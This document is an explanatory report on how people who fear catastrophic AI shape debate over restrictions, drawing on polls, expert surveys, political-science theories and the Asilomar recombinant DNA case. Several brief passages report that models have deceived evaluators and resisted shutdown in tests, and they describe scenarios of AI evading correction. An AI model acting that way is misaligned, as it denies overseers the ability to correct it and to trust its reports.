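# How people who fear catastrophic AI influence which restrictions governments debate and adopt

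## Who fears catastrophic AI, and in what sense are they a minority?

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity, and they want governments to restrict it. They include prize-winning computer scientists, employees of the companies that build the most capable models, policy institutes and street protesters. The worry is about as old as computing, but it became a political matter in 2023, and governments have argued about restrictions since then. That spring, an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause on some AI research. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known people in the field signed it.

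### What the worried expect and what they want

People who fear catastrophic AI have two main scenarios in mind. In the first, people lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its developers never intended and can get around attempts to correct it or switch it off. In the second, someone uses AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Evidence for one scenario is often not evidence for the other, and many people believe in only one. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

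In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of basic institutions, though laws set their own thresholds. An existential risk is a chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. An engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

AIPI, a policy institute that favours regulation, summarises the dispute in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Supporters of restrictions point out that leading models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that the abilities now speeding up drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to build. Opponents answer that early rules would sacrifice large economic gains and let China gain strategic ground.

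"Restriction" here means any binding limit on building or releasing AI. From mildest to strictest, the usual proposals are:

- Disclosure: a developer has to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Testing: a developer has to check a model for dangerous abilities before release, or let outsiders check it.
- Safety standards: a model has to clear a bar that somebody other than its developer sets.
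- Licensing: nobody may release a model (in some versions, train one) without an agency's approval, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs.
- A pause: developers stop building more capable systems for a fixed time, or until they meet some condition.
- A ban: the law forbids a kind of AI outright, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most or all intellectual tasks.

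Most proposals are aimed at frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models of their time.

People who fear catastrophic AI disagree widely about how strict the restrictions should be. The most prominent researchers among them are Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Both signed the CAIS statement, which proposes no restrictions, and that is probably part of why so many people could sign it.

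AI company staff mostly base their concerns on how their own employers behave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Within days, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly said there was more than a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Some staff want their company to slow down, some want legal protection for colleagues who speak out, and some want rules that bind every company at once, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

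Policy institutes tend to work on moderate restrictions, such as testing and standards, for which a legislator can introduce a bill fairly soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is an exception, and wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. Protest groups also favor some of the strictest measures. PauseAI campaigns for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models, and the smaller Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

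### How many people believe it

Whether people who fear catastrophic AI are a minority depends on whether one counts everyone with that fear, only those who rank it above other issues, or only those with power where decisions are made. These counts give very different answers, and much of the confusion about "what the public thinks" comes from switching between them.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reported that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement in 2023 and 26% disagreed. In a separate online poll of 2,444 adults that April, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only an estimated 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. The two results are compatible because a person can consider AI a global danger and still rank it below the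 others. In the same April poll, 72% said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the reasons given by those who disagreed. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems deserved priority ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that AI was not a threat yet. Under 9% argued that humans would always keep control. Much of the opposition in 2023 was therefore about when AI would become a threat and whether other problems were more important. The "not yet" answers in particular rested on how weak AI looked then (one respondent mentioned Siri's trouble with dictation), and AI has become far more capable since.

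Several pollsters returned to the question in 2026, some just after the September warnings. The magazine The Argument polled voters in early summer and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Public First ran a poll for Politico in mid-September, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik published a breakdown of the answers in Chinese, in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Here are the main results beside older ones.

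| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023, via Rethink Priorities | US adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction, with no time limit | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 or 50 years | At least moderately likely: 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025, via SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
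| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, via Sputnik | Americans, online | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |

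The share of worried Americans is 9% or 73%, depending on the row of the table. Including a time limit in the question lowers the share a lot. Using the word "concerned" raises it, because almost anyone can be concerned about extinction in the sense that it would be bad. Rethink Priorities noted of an earlier YouGov question that people may interpret the word as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

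The 63% in Common Dreams' headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) matches the sum of the top two groups of answers in the Politico poll. Those respondents had rated a risk as moderate or higher, which is weaker than fearing it.

The gap between YouGov's 53% in October 2025 and The Argument's 27% eight months later is hard to explain. One polled adults and the other registered voters, and the wording differed, but the gap is wide enough that quoting either figure alone is risky.

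Some of the growth in concern since 2023 looks real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in a recent poll, while concern among conservatives barely changed (45%, then 44%). General unease about AI, however, was no higher in June 2026 than in the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026, before the September warnings.

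### What wording and response bias do

Two polls from early 2023 show how much a poll's design can affect its results. Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months later, Rethink Priorities got 48% on a similar question. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people think of a hostile robot, while Rethink Priorities offered more finely graded answers. Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in online studies. Pollsters can reweight such a sample to match the country in age, sex or party, but they can't easily correct for other differences between people who join a research website and people who don't.

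Questions that supply their own examples lead respondents even more strongly. In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll from the campaign group Demand Progress, 63% agreed that AI could soon be "used in ways that are dangerous". The question itself went on to mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users, yet 17% still answered no.

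Opposing arguments change poll results less than one might guess. In 2023, YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause across three wordings, including 60% for the one with a short opposing statement. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral text and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Its researchers worried about a different problem, that people might make up answers on the spot because somebody asked, which they called pseudo-opinions. Experiments that deliberately vary a message can separate some of these effects, which ordinary polls mostly can't do.

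Support is broad for moderate restrictions and thinner for the strictest ones. In September 2026, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation. Public First's respondents favoured a pause by 48% to 31%, according to Sputnik. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Some of the people who backed a pause probably wanted a slowdown but were not offered that option.

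### How few people rank it first

In political science, an issue's salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. People who fear catastrophic AI and rank it high among issues are a small minority by any measure.

The clearest evidence comes from The Argument, which asked the same 3,008 voters about the likelihood of extinction from AI and about their top issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2%, or roughly sixty people in the sample, did both. Around two thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two therefore did not think extinction likely. They may well have been worried about jobs, since Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next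 twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

That 2% is the closest thing to a count of the people for whom catastrophic AI risk is a leading political concern, who might be called the concerned minority. The figure is rough, since rounding alone could move it by half, and it predates September.

Other rankings gave similar results. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts to choose the most important issue for Congress, and 1% chose AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that by late October voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. An AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead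 of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). All of these polls were taken before the vote, and exit polls are separate evidence.

It is easy to read too much into a 1% result, because a question that allows only one answer produces low percentages for all but the top few issues. In the Navigator Research survey, the conflict with Iran got 2% and housing got 1%, but that doesn't mean Americans were indifferent to war or rent. Rankings also change. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* describes polling in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

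Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks people can expect extinction and still vote on grocery prices because the danger stays theoretical until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion, where polling before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little hint of how much opinion would shift afterwards. Consistent with this, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that daily worry was more strongly associated with a general expectation that AI would do harm than with a belief in extinction. Another explanation is that many of the 27% gave a pollster a quick answer and don't hold the belief in any sense that would guide action. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because only real belief is likely to turn into votes after a scare.

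### What the experts think

AI researchers disagree about the danger more widely than specialists in most fields. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field). In the largest survey, by the research group AI Impacts, a large minority of respondents, roughly 40%, gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress.

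Field's own survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the respondents therefore agreed with both statements, so thinking that researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe evidently does not mean expecting one.

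The 10% response rate is a serious weakness. If the people who ignored the email would have split evenly on the first question, agreement in the whole group would be about 53%, and the 77% would mostly reflect who replied. Nobody knows how they would have split. People who care about AI safety seem more likely to open a survey about it, though irritated sceptics may be keen to answer too.

Field's most quoted finding is about how familiar experts are with the arguments for AI risk. One central argument for expecting loss of control is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Field concludes that the concepts should be explained better,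 on the view that unfamiliarity contributes to doubt. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried go and read the literature. Recruitment also makes the result harder to interpret, because safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning.

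Both surveys are weak evidence of what researchers believe now, because they predate the AI systems of 2026. Field warns that results from even a few years earlier may no longer hold.

### Who holds the power

Polls of the public don't measure how many of the people who make decisions about AI share the fear. Some of them want action, including Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator who called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime in September 2026, according to Common Dreams. Inside AI companies, executives make the decisions, and 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

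The evidence is better on what congressional staff think voters want. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections. Inflation was among the choices of 93% of staff, while only 6% chose AI and data centres, counted together (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans). These staff advise members of Congress on which bills are worth their time, and their answers suggest that few expected ignoring AI to hurt a member in the midterms.

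## How can a minority change what a government debates and decides?

If congressional staff expect no trouble from ignoring AI, people who fear a catastrophe have to get officials to consider a restriction and then, as a separate task, get enough of them to adopt it. A street protest can help get a restriction considered but do almost nothing to get it adopted. A well-connected lobbyist can sometimes get a clause adopted without any newspaper coverage.

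### Getting a proposal considered

Agenda setting is the process that decides which problems and proposals officials consider. Around 1960, many political scientists measured power by looking at who got their way in disputed decisions. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, is the best-known example. Researchers who used this method usually concluded that many people shared power. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that the method misses the power to stop an issue from coming up for decision.

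Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from Dahl's own book. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power. But Dahl also noticed that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would fight, which would leave the same record of votes.

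A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called this "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The paper also drew on the older "rule of anticipated reactions". For example, a president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will have a perfect record of getting bills passed, but may have no power over Congress.

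This rule predicts that much of the opposition to strict AI restrictions never shows up in a vote. A legislator who expects a licensing bill to die in committee doesn't write one, so nobody votes against it, and a count of defeated bills understates the opposition. The same rule can also help people who fear catastrophic AI. If companies or legislators begin to plan around how these people will react, the people have gained some power without winning anything visible.

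A bill may be missing simply because nobody wanted it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for confusing nondecisions that somebody engineers with those that follow from a general bias in the system, and found their approach little help for empirical work. That seems fair as a complaint about measurement. Researchers can partly address it by asking the people who draft bills what they took out before anyone else saw the text, and whose reaction they were worried about.

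### Policy windows

The most widely used account of why governments take up certain proposals when they do comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon's evidence was 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains Kingdon's theory that policymaking consists of three "streams" that run more or less independently. Kingdon proposed this in place of the textbook order, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and officials choose the best one. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists spend years working on solutions. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups, and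 it determines whether officials want to act. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone has used them.

Attention shifts faster than people can draft a policy, so a proposal usually has to exist before the crisis. Kingdon described a process of "softening", in which congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts keep revising an idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and politicians. The resulting version is often scaled back. "Policy entrepreneurs", who commit their time and reputation to a proposal, then wait for a problem they can attach it to.

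For AI, the theory predicts that after a scare Congress will take up proposals that specialists have already softened. That favours disclosure and testing over a ban on superintelligence, because supporters of a ban have left more questions unanswered about how it would work. The theory also suggests that much of the weakening of proposals that worried people complain about happens years before any vote.

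When a crisis opens a window for new policy, people other than those who predicted it can use it too. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026) reports work by Khanal and colleagues, who call big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can work in all three streams at once, by drawing attention to the problems they prefer, offering their own platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. After an AI disaster, the best-drafted bill in Washington could well come from one of these companies.

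Not every shock opens a policy window. Kingdon thought that even a major event holds attention only if it reinforces a worry people already had. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland which found that much depends on whether the cause and the harm are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. An AI accident with a disputed cause might therefore change less than many people expect. The warnings of September 2026 are an obvious candidate for a policy window, although they were not a disaster.

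Signé also reports a study by Daniel Schiff, who compared social media with the attention of policymakers. Public discussion of AI's economic side led policymakers to pay more attention to AI. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. The risk of extinction doesn't fit neatly into either category. If Congress treats it like ethics, worries about jobs will probably get AI onto the agenda sooner than worries about survival.

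A serious weakness of Kingdon's theory is that windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance, so it is probably more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Researchers also apply it inconsistently. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles applying the theory between 2014 and 2022, and they cite an earlier review which found that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. The theory was first used to describe the US federal government, and Cairney and Zahariadis note that it seems to fit less well in countries such as Britain, where one party can control Parliament.

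### Veto points

Kingdon mostly explained how proposals get considered, and later researchers extended his theory to adoption. Signé describes a version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that has two windows. In the "agenda window", a problem and a solution are combined in a proposal. In the "decision window", the proposal needs votes, so party numbers and veto power matter. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, and that other people then bargain over what to do. This bargaining can easily weaken a strong commitment before it becomes law.

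A veto point is a person or body that can stop a proposal by refusing it. A bill in the US Congress usually has to get past a committee in each chamber, a vote in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president. If a bill has a 70% chance at each of these five points, and the chances are independent, it has a 17% chance of becoming law. Real chances aren't independent, because a single election or scandal can shift all five at once. This is a large part of why policy windows, the short periods when a proposal is more likely to pass, matter.

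Veto points help whoever prefers the law as it is. Where no restriction exists yet, they help the AI companies. But if the companies want Congress to pass a law that displaces state laws (preemption), they need agreement at every veto point, while their opponents need only one ally at any of them. People who fear catastrophe should therefore find it easier to stop bills they dislike than to pass bills they want.

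The forum essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* similarly argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, citing the failed repeal of Obamacare and the cancelled extension of the Keystone XL pipeline. It concludes that AI's unpopularity favours safety, but this doesn't follow where developers can go ahead without anyone's permission, because blocking new laws leaves them free to continue. The argument works much better for data centres, which need local approval. The essay also suggests that companies which sense hostility may spend more on safety to head off regulation, or at least on public relations, which would be another example of the rule of anticipated reactions.

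### Who gets organised

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group has more at stake in total.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each, or $1 billion in total. Even acting alone, one company would gain from funding a $10 million campaign against the rule if the campaign lowered the chance of the rule passing by more than five percentage points. Now suppose the rule is worth a total of $2 billion to 200 million adults. That is twice what the companies stand to lose, but only $10 per person. A $10 donation makes no noticeable difference, and people who don't donate still benefit if the rule passes. Most people will therefore leave the donating to others, which economists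 call free riding.

Even the risk of extinction gives people little self-interested reason to donate to a campaign for AI restrictions. Suppose someone would pay $1 million to have a restriction in place, and a $100 donation raises the odds of passage by one in a million. The donation is worth only $1 to that person. The calculation changes only for people who also care about strangers, because they count the same tiny improvement in the odds across hundreds of millions of lives. Worried people can still organise, but Olson's argument implies that they need something beyond self-interest, such as moral commitment, private rewards like jobs and friendships, or a donor rich enough to pay for a campaign alone.

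Data from Washington partly support this. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports data on 1,244 organisations active on federal issues around 2000. Citizens' groups were the most numerous type, with 329, so many people had overcome free riding. But these groups spent an average of about $178,000 each on lobbying, compared with about $1.05 million for business corporations and $1.26 million for trade associations. Only 25% of citizens' groups had hired outside lobbyists, compared with 78% of corporations.

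Student loans were a clear case of the imbalance. Banks made the loans and collected fees while the government guaranteed repayment, so students paid more than if they had borrowed directly from the government. The arrangement lasted because bankers organise better than students and because it was already law. In 2010, a year after the book came out, Congress ended new loans of this kind.

### What lobbying achieves

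Baumgartner and colleagues tried to study a random sample of lobbying issues, because most of what people believe about lobbying comes from memorable cases, which are unlikely to be typical. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

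After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side with more campaign contributions on 47%, both about what chance would give. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich and poor organisations were often on the same side. Another is that a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded response.

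People worried about AI still have reason to care about being outspent. The two sides had roughly similar resources on most of these issues, so there were few very unequal fights to study. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more resources than the other side did help during the first two years, though for the side seeking change the effect had vanished after four. They also stress that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so the rich can do well simply because policy stays the same.

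The president mattered more than any lobby. With other factors held constant, existing policy had an expected 24% chance of changing within two years when the administration wasn't defending it and a 6% chance when it was. Policy changed significantly within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended it.

A reasonable default assumption is that any given two-year Congress won't pass a particular AI restriction, and that a hostile White House makes passage much less likely. The evidence is more encouraging for advocates who persist. Ten more issues went from no change to significant change in the second two years, and on 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the study period and continued after it.

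The study also found that significant change was twice as common as modest change, which casts some doubt on the idea that Congress mostly passes watered-down compromises. But Baumgartner and colleagues judged outcomes partly by what advocates were asking for at the time. Advocates who had already softened their proposal could get nearly all of it and still fall far short of what they first wanted.

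All this evidence is more than twenty years old and predates the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision, which led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to examine whether business groups have gained an advantage since. Most of those issues also concerned programmes that had existed for years. A lot of AI policy is new, so existing policy may have less of an advantage there.

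### Two experiments on determined minorities

Psychologists have studied how a few people without authority change other people's minds. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic experiment, which Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux published in 1969. Groups of six people named the colour of blue slides that differed only in brightness. Four people in each group were real participants, and the other two worked for the experimenters and called the slides green.

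When the pair called every slide green, participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time. In a control group, where people answered privately and nobody tried to influence them, the figure was 0.25%. When the pair called a third of the slides blue, the figure was 1.25%, which was not reliably different from the control group. Afterwards each participant judged colours that ran gradually from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent pair started seeing green earlier than the control group did.

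In 1976, Moscovici and Lage compared minorities with majorities. A consistent minority of two got 10.07% green answers, while a consistent majority of four got 40.16%. An inconsistent majority got 12.07%, slightly more than the consistent minority. But only the consistent minority changed where people drew the line between blue and green in the later test. Moscovici concluded that majorities win public agreement, while minorities change people's private views. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a view attributed to a minority even changed the colour of the afterimage people saw once a slide was gone. That claim is surprising, and other laboratories would need to replicate it before anyone could safely rely on it.

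If the pattern holds in politics, warnings about AI should change officials' answers in anonymous surveys before they change votes. A consistent minority can also lose influence by being too rigid. In a 1974 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, a pair who varied their answers consistently with the brightness of the slide had more influence than a pair who always repeated "green". Gabriel Mugny later found that minorities won more open agreement when they said they were "rather" in favour of an extreme position than when they said they were "absolutely" in favour. He advised minorities to be flexible with the public and unyielding with the people in power. That advice is hard for campaigners to follow in a legislature, where they need the votes of the people in power.

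The other experiment is the source of the popular claim that 25% is enough to change a society. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the experimenters paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

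Each of five trials compared a group in which confederates made up less than 25% of members with one in which they made up 25% or more. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the groups with 25–27% confederates, 72–100% of the other members were using it, and at 31% all of them were. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one trial, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

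Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model predicts a lower threshold when people have short memories and a slightly higher one when they are attached to the old convention.

Neither experiment's findings transfer simply to a legislature. Participants in Moscovici's experiment had no money riding on the color of the slides, and those in Centola's had no commitment to the old name. Centola's participants earned money by matching, so they gained from adopting the new name once enough others used it. An AI company facing a costly restriction has no such reason to accept it and can pay people to argue against it. Legislatures also have gatekeepers, such as committee chairs, who can block a proposal, while nobody in Centola's experiment could stop participants from typing the new name. Voting thresholds are fixed too. In a Senate that needs 60 votes to end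 debate, 41 determined senators can block most bills, but 25 can neither block nor pass one on their own.

Centola's confederates stuck to their position in every round, so the comparable group is the concerned minority, roughly 2% of voters, and even they might not hold out like that. The fact that 27% of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely therefore doesn't mean the tipping point has passed. The experiment seems more relevant to professional norms, such as whether AI researchers think it normal to release a model without publishing its safety tests. Researchers do gain from acting as their colleagues do, although their managers have much more power than anyone in Centola's groups.

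### A few voters who care a lot

Elections give a determined minority a different way to influence government, because a vote doesn't record intensity, meaning how strongly a person cares about the outcome on one issue. Single-issue voters are the extreme case, since they will change sides over that issue.

Suppose that 52 of 100 voters support the incumbent and 48 support the challenger. The challenger then adopts an AI restriction that 60 voters mildly oppose and 8 strongly want. The restriction would lose badly in a referendum. But 5 of the 8 had been planning to vote for the incumbent and now switch, while none of the 60 cares enough to change their vote, so the challenger wins by 53 to 47. The table shows how easily this result can change.

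| What happens | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone mentions AI | 52 | 48 |
| Five supporters of the restriction switch to the challenger | 47 | 53 |
| The five stay at home instead | 47 | 48 |
| The five switch, but five equally committed opponents leave the challenger | 52 | 48 |
| The five switch, but advertising wins four other voters for the incumbent | 51 | 49 |
| The incumbent adopts the restriction too, so nobody switches | 52 | 48 |

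Strong feelings about an issue help only the side that has more of them among voters willing to switch candidates. Sixty mild opponents did not reduce the gain, but five committed ones cancelled it. Campaign money works even if nobody comes to care about AI, because the ads can be about taxes or the challenger's character. A credible threat to switch votes can achieve more than switching them, as in the last row, where the minority's candidate loses but the minority still gets its restriction.

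In practice, worried voters have less power to change a result than the example suggests. If they are 2% of voters and half of them support each candidate, only 1% of voters can switch from the leading candidate to the other. That would turn a 52–48 result into 51–49, and it would change the winner only in races with a margin below two points. But in a primary with 20% turnout, the same 2% could make up a tenth of the voters if all of them voted. They would also have to know where the candidates stand and believe that a candidate who promised a restriction would deliver it.

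US policy on Cuba shows that a minority with intense views can block change when conditions favor it. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a coalition of farm groups that pushed for years to sell more food to Cuba. Many Cuban-Americans in South Florida fiercely opposed any help to the Castro government, and Florida was a large state that could decide a presidential election. Presidents of both parties left the basic policy alone, and the farm groups' bills failed. But the Cuban-Americans were defending existing policy and were concentrated in a swing state, whereas people who fear AI mostly want new laws, and nothing suggests that they are similarly concentrated.

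Whether intensity ought to count for more than numbers is a separate question. As for what a minority needs in order to succeed, the theories give quite different answers:

| Theory or study | What a minority needs |
|---|---|
| Bachrach and Baratz on agendas | Someone with access who raises the proposal despite the reaction they expect |
| Kingdon on policy windows | A recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing officials, all at the same time |
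| Veto points | Agreement at every point to pass a law, or one ally at one point to block it |
| Olson on organisation | Moral commitment, private rewards or a rich donor, to overcome free riding |
| Baumgartner and colleagues on lobbying | Allies in government, a president who isn't opposed, and years of persistence |
| Moscovici on consistency | A united group that keeps to the same core claim |
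| Centola and colleagues on tipping points | About a quarter of the group fully committed, rewards for matching others, and no committed opponents |
| Intensity in elections | Enough voters who will switch over the issue to decide a close race, and fewer equally committed opponents |

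## What did worried minorities achieve with earlier technologies?

Small groups of worried people have slowed valuable technologies before. Three well-documented cases are recombinant DNA, nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. These groups used a different method in each case, and each method depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

| | Recombinant DNA | US nuclear power | GM crops in Europe |
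|---|---|---|---|
| Who worried | Leading molecular biologists, then some city residents | Local residents and environmental groups | Environmental and consumer groups, Green parties |
| How few | Seven scientists at the first meeting, eleven in the end | Local groups, plant by plant | Small campaign groups, with mild support from many shoppers |
| Where they pressed | Journals, a conference, the main research funder | Licensing hearings and courts | Supermarkets, the press, national ministers |
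| What they restricted | Some gene-splicing experiments | Permission to build and run reactors | New approvals, and later planting |
| For how long | A pause of about seven months, then rules that loosened from 1978 | Months or years per reactor, and no new orders for about 30 years | More than five years for approvals, and planting is still rare |

### Biologists who paused their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy over it to 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that might have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off that part of the work.

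By 1973 biologists had a simple way to join DNA from almost any source. In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three months later the group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

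Nobody could enforce this request, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the request came from some of the most respected people in a small field, that it covered only some experiments and was meant to last only until a conference the next year, and that no company had a product to lose yet.

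About 150 scientists, whom Berg had chosen, attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. One evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government agencies the scientists might face. Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. On the last morning they agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. Only four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped call for the pause but now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions.

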